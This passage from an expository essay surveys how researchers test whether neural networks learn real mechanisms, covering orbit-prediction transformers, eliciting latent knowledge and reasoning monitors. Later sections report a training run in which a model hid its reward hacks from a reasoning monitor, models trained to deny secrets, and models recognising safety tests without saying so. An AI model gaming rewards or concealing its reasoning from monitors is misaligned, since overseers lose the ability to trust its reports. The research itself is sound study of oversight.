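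The method is easiest to follow in another of their experiments, in which a marker moves along a line of five positions. It starts at position 1, and each input is a list of moves: left, right or stay. "Right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The probe then works as follows:

1. Assign 0 or 1 to each position at random, and label every list of moves by the position where it ends.
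2. Fine-tune a copy of the trained network on 100 labelled lists.
3. Record the copy's answers for new lists.
4. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. Compare the answers for pairs of lists.

If the network uses the position, each copy should give the same answer for two lists that end in the same place. It should often give different answers for lists that end in different places, since their random labels differ half the time. Vafa and colleagues measured both properties, because a network that always answered 0 would score perfectly on the first and fail the second. On both measures, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

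All five types of network they tested had learned to predict legal moves 100% of the time. Yet the transformer scored only 0.48 for treating equal states alike and 0.68 for distinguishing different ones. An LSTM, an older design that updates a running memory after each move, scored 0.78 and 0.92. A network's design therefore affected what it learned, even among networks that predicted legal moves perfectly.

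Planetary states vary continuously, so no two are exactly equal. Vafa and colleagues therefore used random linear functions of the state as labels and measured the distance between the transformer's predictions for each pair of inputs. They compared this distance with the one produced by an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state. The two distances should match if the transformer generalises from the state, but they matched poorly. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

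### Looking for a force law

Newton's law gives the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at a distance r:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict this force for the eight planets of our solar system, providing the correct value at 1% of the points. The predicted forces at the other points were poor.

The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 systems. They ran symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions. The search could combine addition, multiplication, inverses, exponentials, sines and cosines. It produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's law. Two of them were F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same search recovered the correct law all five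 times from an oracle's predictions.

All five samples came from one fine-tuned transformer, which computes a single function. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. A more cautious reading is that no short formula describes this function, so the search fitted the peculiarities of each sample. The cosine formula supports this reading. The simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the sun's mass, so if m₁ is in solar masses, the formula is practically constant at about 0.54.

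The oracle averaged the forces from the two training examples with the most similar states. It contained no law of gravity, yet symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its predictions. Symbolic regression therefore measures whether predictions are accurate enough to follow the law. Recovering the correct formula would not have proved that the transformer used Newton's law, although a wrong formula is evidence against it.

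The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because the oracle received the masses. A light planet follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, so the transformer could not work out the planet's mass from its positions, although the force depends on it. Vafa and colleagues included two correct force values from each test orbit in the training data, but the network could use these to account for the planet's mass only by memorising a separate factor for each of 1,000 orbits.

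Two other results avoid this problem. In the solar-system test, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the planet's mass from the task. They also trained a second transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably and their motion reveals the masses. The search still found a wrong formula, F ∝ m₁/exp(r).

### Wrong boards with the right legal moves

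If the networks don't generalise from the true state, they may be using a simplified version of it. Vafa and colleagues tested this with Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. They trained networks on 20 million games, written as lists of moves, to predict the next move. Here the state is the arrangement of discs. Two different boards can have the same legal moves, so predicting the next move depends less on telling such boards apart.

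The transformer's top move was legal 99.9% of the time. On the inductive bias probe, it scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones. A transformer that had never been trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on the game had made the network worse at telling boards apart. As expected, the trained transformer scored lower at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves (0.46) than boards with different legal moves (0.63). The other four types of network showed the same pattern.

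Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board from the moves. It often misplaced some discs, but the reconstructed board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one, so the network had recovered enough of the board for its original training task.

Learning Othello did help with some new tasks. When the researchers trained transformers to report which colour had more discs, the one that had learned Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one that hadn't. So the network had learned something useful about the board, even if it didn't generalise from the complete board when it had only 100 examples.

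### Did fine-tuning hide the force?

Fine-tuning changes a network, so a poor result afterwards may not reflect what the network contained before. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, make this objection. They repeated the orbit experiment, but also trained a linear probe to read the force from the transformer's internal activity without changing the transformer. They tested each method on 50 sets of orbits from outside the range of the training data:

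| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged transformer | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole transformer | 0.05 | 81.5% |

After full fine-tuning, a planet's speed and distance were harder to read from the transformer's activity, but the mass was not. Internò and colleagues blame this on the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of the sun. That objection is reasonable for the solar-system test but less convincing for the formula search, because Vafa and colleagues had fine-tuned the network used there on thousands of systems whose stars ranged from half to five times the sun's mass.

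The probe also did not fully recover Newton's law. Internò and colleagues chose which layer to probe by its performance on the same 50 test sets, which may have raised the score slightly. A correlation of 0.91 means the probe's output accounts for at most 83% of the variation in the force. A formula search on that output found a 1/r² term, but with other terms added to it. Even if a probe can read the force from the transformer, the transformer may not use it in its forecasts.

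A later study, *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026), found almost no readable force in similar networks. It also used transformers with about 109 million parameters and 7,000 bins, but trained them on only 100,000 orbits. Four versions were probed for acceleration, the force divided by the planet's mass. The squared error was between 0.987 and 0.994 times that of a probe that always predicts zero. These networks forecast orbits less accurately than the one Vafa and colleagues trained, and they predicted movements relative to the star instead of absolute positions. These differences make the two findings compatible, but the later study shows that a network can learn to forecast orbits reasonably well without its activity containing a force that a linear probe can read.

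### How design choices favour an ellipse or a force

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the original failure to choices in the transformer's design, beginning with the 7,000 bins. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are adjacent in space, but the transformer starts out treating them as unrelated symbols and must learn from the data that they are neighbours. In a simpler test with sine waves, networks trained on little data learned a better map of space with 128 bins than with 7,000.

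Large bins have a drawback too, since they make the effect of gravity harder to detect. For a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t+1) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−1) + g(t)Δt².

The first two terms continue the last movement in a straight line at the same speed. The third, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, bends the path towards the star. For the earth and a time step of one week, the third term is 0.0146 AU, slightly more than the width of one of the 7,000 bins (0.0143 AU). At Jupiter's distance from the sun, the term is only about a twenty-sixth of a bin, so three consecutive weekly positions contain almost no information about the force, and a network has to use a much longer stretch of the orbit.

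Liu and colleagues therefore gave the network continuous coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had also tried this but found that bins worked better, probably because small errors build up when a network makes each new prediction from its earlier ones. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, these errors often sent the planet into the sun or out of the system within 50 steps. Adding moderate random noise to the past positions during training made the network much more robust. With the best amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate forecasts than the best choice of bins, whatever the size of the training set.

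They then varied how many past positions the network received and used linear probes to look for the force and the shape of the orbit. The astronomer Johannes Kepler had found that planetary orbits are ellipses long before Newton explained why. An ellipse is defined by the lengths of its long and short axes and by its orientation.

| Past positions available | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
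|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

Intermediate numbers of positions gave intermediate results. Two positions favour learning the force because they already supply the first two terms of the equation above, so the network only has to add the acceleration. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to the past path and continue along it.

However, the acceleration depends on the star's mass, which two positions are not enough to determine. For the force to be so easy to read, the mass must have been the same, or nearly the same, in all the simulated systems. The network with two positions may therefore have learned only how strongly a star of that mass attracts planets at each distance, rather than Newton's general law.

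The network with 100 positions made better forecasts. An ellipse fitted to many points averages out their errors, while calculating a movement from only two points magnifies them. A developer who chose the network with the best forecasts would therefore have chosen the one that fits ellipses. A developer choosing this way would also have passed over Tanaka and colleagues' rank-based model, which ignored the irrelevant size of the values.

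The force could still be decoded fairly well from the ellipse-fitting network, with an R² of about 0.9. The correlation that Internò and colleagues found is therefore not evidence that their transformer computed forces instead of fitting ellipses.

Christou and colleagues also trained some of their networks to predict angular momentum, which depends on a planet's mass, distance and velocity and stays constant along an undisturbed orbit, as well as the next position. Over five training runs, the average squared error of the forecasts fell from 0.86 to 0.14 AU², and every run improved. But in two of the five runs, a network trained on a similar quantity that is not conserved did even better. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the extra information about mass and velocity rather than from the conservation law.

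### Why the ellipse is a hard case

The correlates in the earlier cases were accidents of how people had collected the data, or at least could change without affecting the target. But an ellipse follows from Newton's law whenever a light planet orbits a single star, so it will be just as accurate in the next dataset as in this one.

In fact, the simulations themselves relied on ellipses. Vafa and colleagues calculated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation,

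E − e sin E = 2πt / T.

Here t is the time since the planet was closest to the star, T is the length of its year, e measures how elongated the ellipse is, and E is an angle that gives the planet's position on the ellipse. No force appears in the equation. If the forward process is the program that produced the data, a network that works out the ellipse and predicts the planet's motion along it has learned the intended inverse. It has failed to do so only if the forward process is the physics that the program represents.

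In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the work, Liu compares this with catching a ball, whose path people can predict without knowing any equations of motion. Liu argues that several models of the world can explain the same observations equally well, and that fitting ellipses is a valid one if the only task is to predict planetary orbits. On this view, nothing in the transformer's training favored a model based on forces.

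An ellipse also contains enough information to calculate the acceleration. If a is half the length of its long axis, the acceleration at distance r is

g = 4π²a³ / (T²r²),

directed towards the star. For the earth, a is 1 AU and T is one year, so g is about 39.5 AU per year squared. A network that has worked out the ellipse and the length of the year is therefore one formula away from the acceleration. Fitting ellipses does not fully explain why the transformer's force predictions were so poor. Vafa and colleagues' network either had not represented the ellipse accurately enough or did not learn this last formula from the examples it received.

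### Where the two routes lead to different predictions

To find out whether a network extends an ellipse or calculates forces, experimenters need orbits for which the two methods give different predictions. A third body can produce such an orbit. If it has 1% of the star's mass and is a tenth as far from the planet as the star is, it pulls on the planet as hard as the star does, and the planet leaves its ellipse. A force calculation needs only one more term to account for this pull, while extending the old ellipse soon gives wrong predictions.

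But a failure on this test would be hard to interpret for any of the networks described here. Vafa and colleagues left out the forces between planets, which are small in most real systems. In their simulations, a planet that passes close to another stays on its ellipse, so a network that predicts this has learned its training data correctly. The network that Liu and colleagues trained on two positions may likewise have learned only the attraction towards the star. A fair test would train a network on systems where planets attract one another weakly, then test it on systems where they attract one another strongly.

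A sudden change of speed would be a cleaner test, because it involves no new force. Suppose a planet moves in a circle at 1 AU from the sun and something increases its speed by 10%. Its new orbit is an ellipse that reaches out to 1.53 AU, and its year lengthens from 1 to 1.42 years. One step after the change, a network that uses two positions has all the information it needs. A network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions has 98 from before the change, so its predictions should be wrong at first and improve as the old positions drop out. Changing the star's mass from one system to another would instead favour the network that fits an ellipse, since the mass can be worked out from the timing of 100 positions but not from two.

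Christou and colleagues have run the most extensive tests on altered orbits, but the planets in all of them still follow ellipses. Their basic network for relative movements had a squared error of 0.26 AU² on ordinary orbits, 1.63 on very elongated ones and 16.6 in much longer forecasts. These errors fell to 0.09, 0.76 and 5.0 with an additional training objective that made the network's internal activity change consistently as the planet moved. Predicting such orbits should be possible in principle with or without Newton's law, so the errors measure how well each network performs in unfamiliar conditions but can't be used to tell whether it calculates forces.

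They also tested systems with four planets, although each training system had only one. All four versions in the comparison did worse than repeating the last positions, even though each planet followed the same kind of path as in training. The simulated planets did not affect one another, so this did not test a third body's gravity either.

Vafa, Liu and Christou, each writing with colleagues, report no test in which a third body pulls on the planet or the planet suddenly changes speed. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based network would cope better with unfamiliar motion. The change of speed would be easy to try on their existing networks, since it only requires joining two simulated orbits at the point where they meet.

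## Training a model to report what another model knows

Experimenters can calculate where a planet in a simulated orbit should be and compare that with a network's answer. In AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, some targets are facts that nobody can look up. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, describes one such problem, in which the hidden target is what a model's internal state contains about the world. People can check only some of the answers.

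### The guarded vault

In the example, an AI system operates the machinery of a vault that protects a diamond, and people watch the room through a camera. The core of the system is a predictor, which takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. A second model learns which predicted videos people approve of, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos.

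Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the video alone. A sequence that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake then looks as good as one that protects it. Extra cameras help only until the search finds actions that falsify the view from every camera.

To predict that the camera will show a diamond after a theft, however, the predictor must somehow have represented the fake. Christiano and colleagues list signs of knowledge, though they have no formal definition of it. One sign is that some feature of the model's computation reliably correlates with the fact, and that the model predicts better because of this correlation. A successful probe alone would not show that the model meets this condition.

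They therefore add a reporter, a component that receives the predictor's internal state and a question, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People supply the training answers for simple scenes where they are sure what happened. For example, a weak AI might operate the vault and tamper with the camera only in obvious ways. The hope is that the reporter will also answer correctly about scenes that people can't judge.

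### Two reporters with the same training loss

Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables whose probabilities depend on one another, to work out what the reporter might learn. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person has a single variable for where the diamond is. One possible reporter, the direct translator, is the intended inverse, which searches the predictor's points for the diamond and converts the result into the person's terms. Another possible reporter, the human simulator, takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

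The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?"

| Scene | Correct answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief covers the camera with an obvious fake picture | No | No | No |
| A thief tampers with the camera in a way no person can detect | No | No | Yes |

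The training set can include the first three scenes, because people know the answers. Both reporters get all of them right, so their training loss is equal. Their answers differ only on the last scene, which a person would label "yes".

Mistakes in the labels make training favor the human simulator over the intended reporter, the direct translator. With perfect labels, both get the same score. But if people mislabel 100 of 10,000 training scenes, the direct translator's answers don't match those 100 labels, while the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and gets a perfect score. The ink marks around skin lesions had a similar effect, raising the score of models that used them.

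### Penalties and their counterexamples

If the answers can't separate the two reporters, perhaps the way they compute the answers can. Christiano and colleagues consider training the reporter to minimise

loss on the answers + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Since the first term is equal for both reporters, training should choose the one with the smaller penalty. The difficulty is to find a penalty that is always smaller for the direct translator.

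A penalty on complexity favours a direct translator over a human simulator only when the translator is simpler. It may well be, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person understands the world, while the translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor's state. But the translator's size depends on the predictor, and the simulator's depends only on the person. Suppose the simulator takes a million numbers to specify. A translator for a small predictor might take 100,000, so the penalty would favour the translator. If a larger predictor represents the room as atoms, recognising a diamond might take ten million numbers, and the penalty would favour the simulator.

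Penalising computation time looks better at first, because the simulator has to reason through a person's whole model of the scene to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. But if the training scenes are easy to reason about in human terms, the simulator's computation time stays fixed while the translator's grows with the predictor, so the penalty can come to favour the simulator. Harder training scenes might give the translator a lasting advantage, but only if they are hard for the simulator and not for the translator. An encrypted message, for instance, could be too hard for both. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that someone will find suitable scenes.

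Another option is to penalise a reporter for relying on variables that the predictor computes late. Suppose a thief fools the camera with a fake screen and takes the diamond, and much later the screen rips. The translator can report that the diamond is gone once the predictor has inferred the theft. The simulator needs the predicted video, which is computed last, to determine whether a person would notice the rip. The penalty should therefore favour the translator.

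In the counterexample, the thief first makes sure that the camera will always show a safe diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. At that point the theft is uncertain, but it is certain that nobody will believe it happened. A reporter that answers "yes" once it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so can therefore finish before the translator can answer at all. If this rule ever saves time in training, the penalty favors it.

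Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising reporters that would work with many different predictors, because a simulator needs only the video, while a translator depends on the details of one predictor. But a simulator could store a description of the intended predictor and give nonsense answers for any other. This description can be short if the predictor follows a few simple laws. Another check compares a reporter's answers for two nearly identical scenes, one with visible tampering and one with invisible tampering. A reporter might learn to make its answers look consistent, although they admit their argument for this is far from conclusive.

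The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's state. A bad reporter could earn this reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible after seeing the video. Its answers would then depend on the predictor's state, but not on what the state represents.

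These counterexamples show that each penalty could fail, but they don't show that it would fail in a real network. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can imagine one plausible predictor that defeats it, because they want methods that will still work for much more capable systems. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50%. Experiments are needed to find out how often real networks contain something like a direct translation.

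### Models that err when a name appears

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models whose false answers they could check. They fine-tuned each model to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake if it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 23 + 45 = 78 true and 23 + 45 = 68 false. In a task with pairs of sentences, Bob looks only for words such as "no" and "never" in the second sentence, a clue that Gururangan and colleagues had found in such datasets. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 tasks, which produced 96 quirky models.

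Mallen and colleagues then trained linear probes on the models' internal activity for Alice's questions, using Alice's answers as labels. On these questions, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to predict either. Replacing Alice's name with Bob's changes the output but not the correct answer, which makes this a correlate-swap test with the model's output as the correlate.

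They measured the result as a share of the gap between two reference probes:

share recovered = (AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts, and the floor is the AUC of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder version, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The average floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87, and the best method's AUC was 0.79, so it recovered 75% of the gap.

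The models usually still represented the correct answer when their output was wrong, and a probe could often find it without any examples of the wrong behaviour. Probes in the middle layers mostly matched the correct answer, but some in later layers matched the model's output instead.

Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe reached at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over guessing. If the best layer has an AUC of 0.90, for instance, the chosen layer needs at least 0.88. Applying this rule requires only trusted questions. However, they adopted it partly because middle layers had done better on Bob's questions, and they knew this only because they had the correct answers to those questions.

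They also tried methods that need almost no labels. One, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in the model's activity along which a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to one. It recovered 54% of the gap on the hard questions when it used only Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it used all the questions, including Bob's, even though avoiding labels was supposed to make such methods suitable for questions that people can't answer.

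A more modest aim is to detect untrustworthy outputs without finding the right answers. Mallen and colleagues recorded the probe outputs from every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far new cases departed from that pattern. The best versions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUC of 0.95.

Part of that score may come from the name itself. In three tasks, the models had hardly learned to answer differently for Bob, yet most AUCs were between 0.7 and 0.9. Testing a third name, for which the model also answers correctly, would show how much of the signal comes from an unfamiliar name rather than a false answer.

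The quirky models may also be easier to read than a model that learned to err in some other way. Mallen and colleagues made only small changes to models that could already answer many of the questions. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead, the best method's share on the hard questions fell from 76% to 69% (averaged over all but the largest model). Bob's mistakes also follow simple rules, unlike the beliefs of a person watching a video.

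### Planted secrets

In 2025, researchers began to test whether they could recover facts that a model withholds. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to describe a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. They recovered it both by questioning the model and by analysing its internal activity.

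Later that year, a larger study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), trained three families of models to use a fact but deny knowing it. One model, for example, wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. An auditor, itself a language model, tried to guess the secret using various techniques. The most effective ones supplied the first words of the model's reply and let it continue, which requires no access to its internal activity.

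The researchers chose the secrets in these experiments, so they can check the models' answers. But the models were trained to deny their secrets, and the right opening words can get around that training. A human simulator has no trained denial to get around. It would give the answer a person would believe, and different opening words would not make it use the predictor's state.

Other work trains models to describe internal activity in words. *Split Personality Training* (2026) mentions two such methods, LatentQA and Activation Oracles, which train a separate decoder. Its own method instead trains a second persona inside the same model to report what the model knows. *MechELK* (2026) combines several techniques to locate a piece of knowledge, check that it affects the model's behaviour, and bring it out. It reports success in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive.

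That figure should be reported alongside the method's accuracy on questions the model answered correctly, because a method for finding hidden knowledge is useful only if it also leaves correct answers alone. On yes-or-no questions, reversing every output would correct all the wrong answers but also make the right ones wrong.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. People can read this reasoning as the model's own account of how it reached the answer, so they don't need a separate reporter. But the reasoning is also an output, and training can change it without changing the behaviour it is supposed to describe.

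*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which this happened by accident. A penalty for reward hacking, meaning getting a high grade without doing the task as intended, also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model failed to mention 11.2% of its reward hacks at the start of training and 36.4% by the end, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

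Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. Anyone monitoring the model by looking for these words would have concluded that hacking was declining. Google could tell otherwise because the solutions contained signs of hacking, which it could check independently of the reasoning.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused them to fall. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the size of the effect may differ in other runs. A drop in mentions is what one would expect if training rewards reasoning for how it looks to a grader, much as it can reward a reporter for reporting what a person would believe.

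### Turning internal activity into text

A model may also do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team is now concentrating on nearer-term safety work. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The alternative to relying on written reasoning is to read the model's internal activity directly.

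Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that does this without labels. It uses three copies of a language model:

1. The first processes a text as usual, and the researchers record its activity at some point as a long list of numbers.
2. The second, the verbaliser, receives those numbers and writes a description in ordinary language.
3. The third, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the numbers.

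Training rewards the second and third copies when the reproduced numbers are close to the originals. It scores the reconstruction because nobody knows the correct description.

This resembles a forward check, but it uses a learned reconstructor instead of a known process. The reconstructor is trained together with the verbaliser, so even a false description can score well if the reconstructor has learned to interpret it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) states that training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, but reports that the descriptions become more informative during training.

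Some descriptions are demonstrably wrong. In one case, the verbaliser reported that the text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", but it did not. Readers can catch such errors by checking the text, but they have no similar way to check a claim about the model's reasoning. A plausible description, like a plausible heat map, is therefore weak evidence on its own.

Anthropic used the method to look for signs that Claude recognised a safety test without saying so. These signs appeared in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, on 26% of the problems in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and in fewer than 1% of real conversations. The verbaliser therefore does not report suspicion for every input. But tests and conversations also differ in content. A verbaliser that was the counterpart of a human simulator could identify from the activity what kind of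 text the model was reading, and write what a model would probably think about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods, such as changing the prompt, which helps to exclude this explanation in those cases.

An audit with a known answer gives firmer evidence. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation that produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An automated auditor without access to the training data had to find the motivation. It succeeded in only 12 to 15% of attempts with the descriptions, and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

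Lindsey's assessment in December 2026 is consistent with these results. Translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on these translations, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

### Tests that fool the judge

In the earlier cases, researchers had the correct answer for every test example, whether it was a diagnosis, a photograph or the measured pose of a ligand. A reporter matters most on questions for which nobody has the correct answer. Its score on questions that people can check cannot be used to tell whether it is a direct translator or a human simulator, because both get the same score on those questions.

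A correlate-swap test can distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, with a person's belief as the correlate. The experimenters need questions whose answers they know and the human judge does not. In a simulated vault, they could stage thefts and harmless events and record what happened. The judge would label scenes from the video alone, and the experimenters would train the reporter only on scenes the judge labeled correctly. They would then test it on thefts that fool the judge. A direct translator would report these thefts, but a human simulator would not.

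Mallen and colleagues cite a 2023 study with a similar design, in which Roger and co-workers trained detection methods only on cases where indirect measurements of an outcome were accurate, then tested whether the methods could still identify the outcome in other cases. The quirky models meet the requirement only in part, because the experimenters know when Bob is wrong, but his errors affect the model's output and not the labels that train the probe.

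Such a test should also record which questions the reporter gets wrong. Mallen and colleagues point out that a reporter no more accurate than people can still be useful if its errors fall on different questions. Suppose a judge and a reporter each get 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong. If they miss the same 100, the reporter adds nothing. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 10 questions, and they disagree on about 180, which people can then investigate.

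Passing would still not prove that the reporter is a direct translator. Christiano and colleagues considered a version in which a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people and then supplies the correct labels. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator exploits number 9, but an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer would fail, but one that simulates a more careful person who checks all hundred would pass. The second reporter would still miss an attack that relies on physics no person understands.

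AI assistants could extend the test by teaching the operator more physics. But the predictor may have learned some things with less computation than any assistant would need to explain them. People could instead try to adopt the predictor's model of the world, but in the worst case that model contains nothing they would recognise as a diamond, so they could not use it to label the scene.

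## What the tests can and cannot show

Blacking out the lungs in an X-ray and filling a protein's pocket with bulky residues are the same test on different material, and their results can mislead in the same ways. The table therefore compares the cases by test. It also includes the parameter shift, in which researchers change a known setting of the forward process and check whether the output changes by the amount expected from the mechanism. Researchers in these cases came close to this test but rarely ran it in full.

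| Test | Model that uses the mechanism | Model that uses the correlate | Case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-input | Does no better than the prior allows | Keeps much of its score | Questions about indoor videos, without the videos | A model that gets the complete input may not use the correlate |
| Mechanism-removal | Changes its output | Keeps its output | ATP placed in a blocked pocket | The altered input may be strange, or may still contain the mechanism elsewhere |
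| Correlate-swap | Keeps its output | Follows the correlate | Image detectors trained with the compression bias reversed | Someone must suspect the correlate and be able to change it alone |
| Held-out-group | Does about as well on the new group | Does worse if the correlate differs there | Brain decoders trained without animals | The correlate may be the same in the new group |
| Forward check | Output reproduces the data | Output may not reproduce the data | Ligand atoms that overlap the protein | Wrong answers pass if they produce similar data |
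| Parameter shift | Output moves by the predicted amount | Output stays put or moves by the wrong amount | Methyl groups added to glucose | Needs an accurate prediction |
| Probe | Contains the mechanism's quantities | May contain them too | Force in the orbit networks | The model may not use what the probe reads |

### When an output survives and when it fails

If experimenters remove the mechanism from the input and the model still gives the right answer, the model didn't need the mechanism for that answer. This holds even when the altered input looks odd, as it did for the pneumonia networks, because oddness can't explain a good score. But the removal has to be complete, and AlphaFold 3 probably still received the original binding pocket through its sequence alignment.

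A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have needed the mechanism or the altered input may have been unlike anything in its training. Doing equal damage to an irrelevant part of the input helps to separate these explanations. Suppose a network is right 90% of the time on complete scans, 60% when a black square covers the diseased region, and 80% when the same square covers healthy tissue. The square accounts for about 10 of the 30 lost points, and the missing sign of disease for about 20. If accuracy were 62% with the square over healthy tissue, the test would provide almost no evidence that the network uses the diseased region.

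Several cases had other controls, such as swapping in an X-ray from another patient with the same diagnosis, or recording the direction of a change in score as well as its size. Training a new network on the covered images also keeps them from being unfamiliar to the network being tested, but the result then applies to the new network and not the original one.

In a correlate-swap test, a changed output is stronger evidence than an unchanged one, provided the swap did not change the mechanism or the target. An unchanged output shows only that the correlate did not determine the output in the cases tested. The correlate might still do so in others.

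### A model with two routes

Suppose a model can use the two cues from the introduction, a mechanism cue that is right 90% of the time and a correlate that is right 95% of the time. It follows the mechanism cue whenever it finds one and uses the correlate otherwise. On untouched data it scores 90%. Randomising the correlate leaves the score at 90%, because the model isn't using it. Blanking the mechanism cue makes the model use the correlate, which raises its score to 95%.

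Neither test shows a loss, so someone who ran only the correlate-swap test would conclude that the model ignores the correlate, and someone who ran only the mechanism-removal test would conclude that it doesn't need the mechanism. But accuracy falls to 50% when the experimenters blank the mechanism cue and randomise the correlate together. Blanking the mechanism cue raises accuracy by 5 points when the correlate is intact and lowers it by 40 when the correlate is random. Researchers have to test all four combinations to find this out.

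The result also depends on how experimenters remove the mechanism cue. If they set it by coin toss instead of blanking it, the model would follow it and score 50% even with the correlate intact. This would show that the model uses the mechanism but hide its ability to use the correlate when the mechanism cue is absent. A thorough experiment would therefore test each cue when it is correct, misleading and absent.

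The second route matters most when the mechanism is hard to see. A network might recognise a large pneumothorax from the lung itself but a small one only from the drain. If researchers tested it by painting out the drains in images of patients with large pneumothoraces, it would pass, but it would still miss small ones in untreated patients.

Some studies of language models do vary two factors. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) tests whether models have linked certain sentence patterns with certain subjects. It changes the words within a pattern, for example to synonyms or antonyms, and separately switches to patterns from other subjects. A model shows signs of a shortcut if its scores stay high when the wording changes but drop sharply when the pattern comes from another subject.

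*UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, begins with a less demanding test that uses existing texts. It sorts them by whether they contain a suspected cue and whether their correct label is the one that usually goes with that cue. The informative texts contain the cue but have a different correct label. If the classifier gives these texts the cue's usual label more often than it gives that label to texts without the cue, it may be relying on the cue, and the method goes on to test edited texts. This screening would miss the two-route model, which ignores the cue as long as the text contains real evidence.

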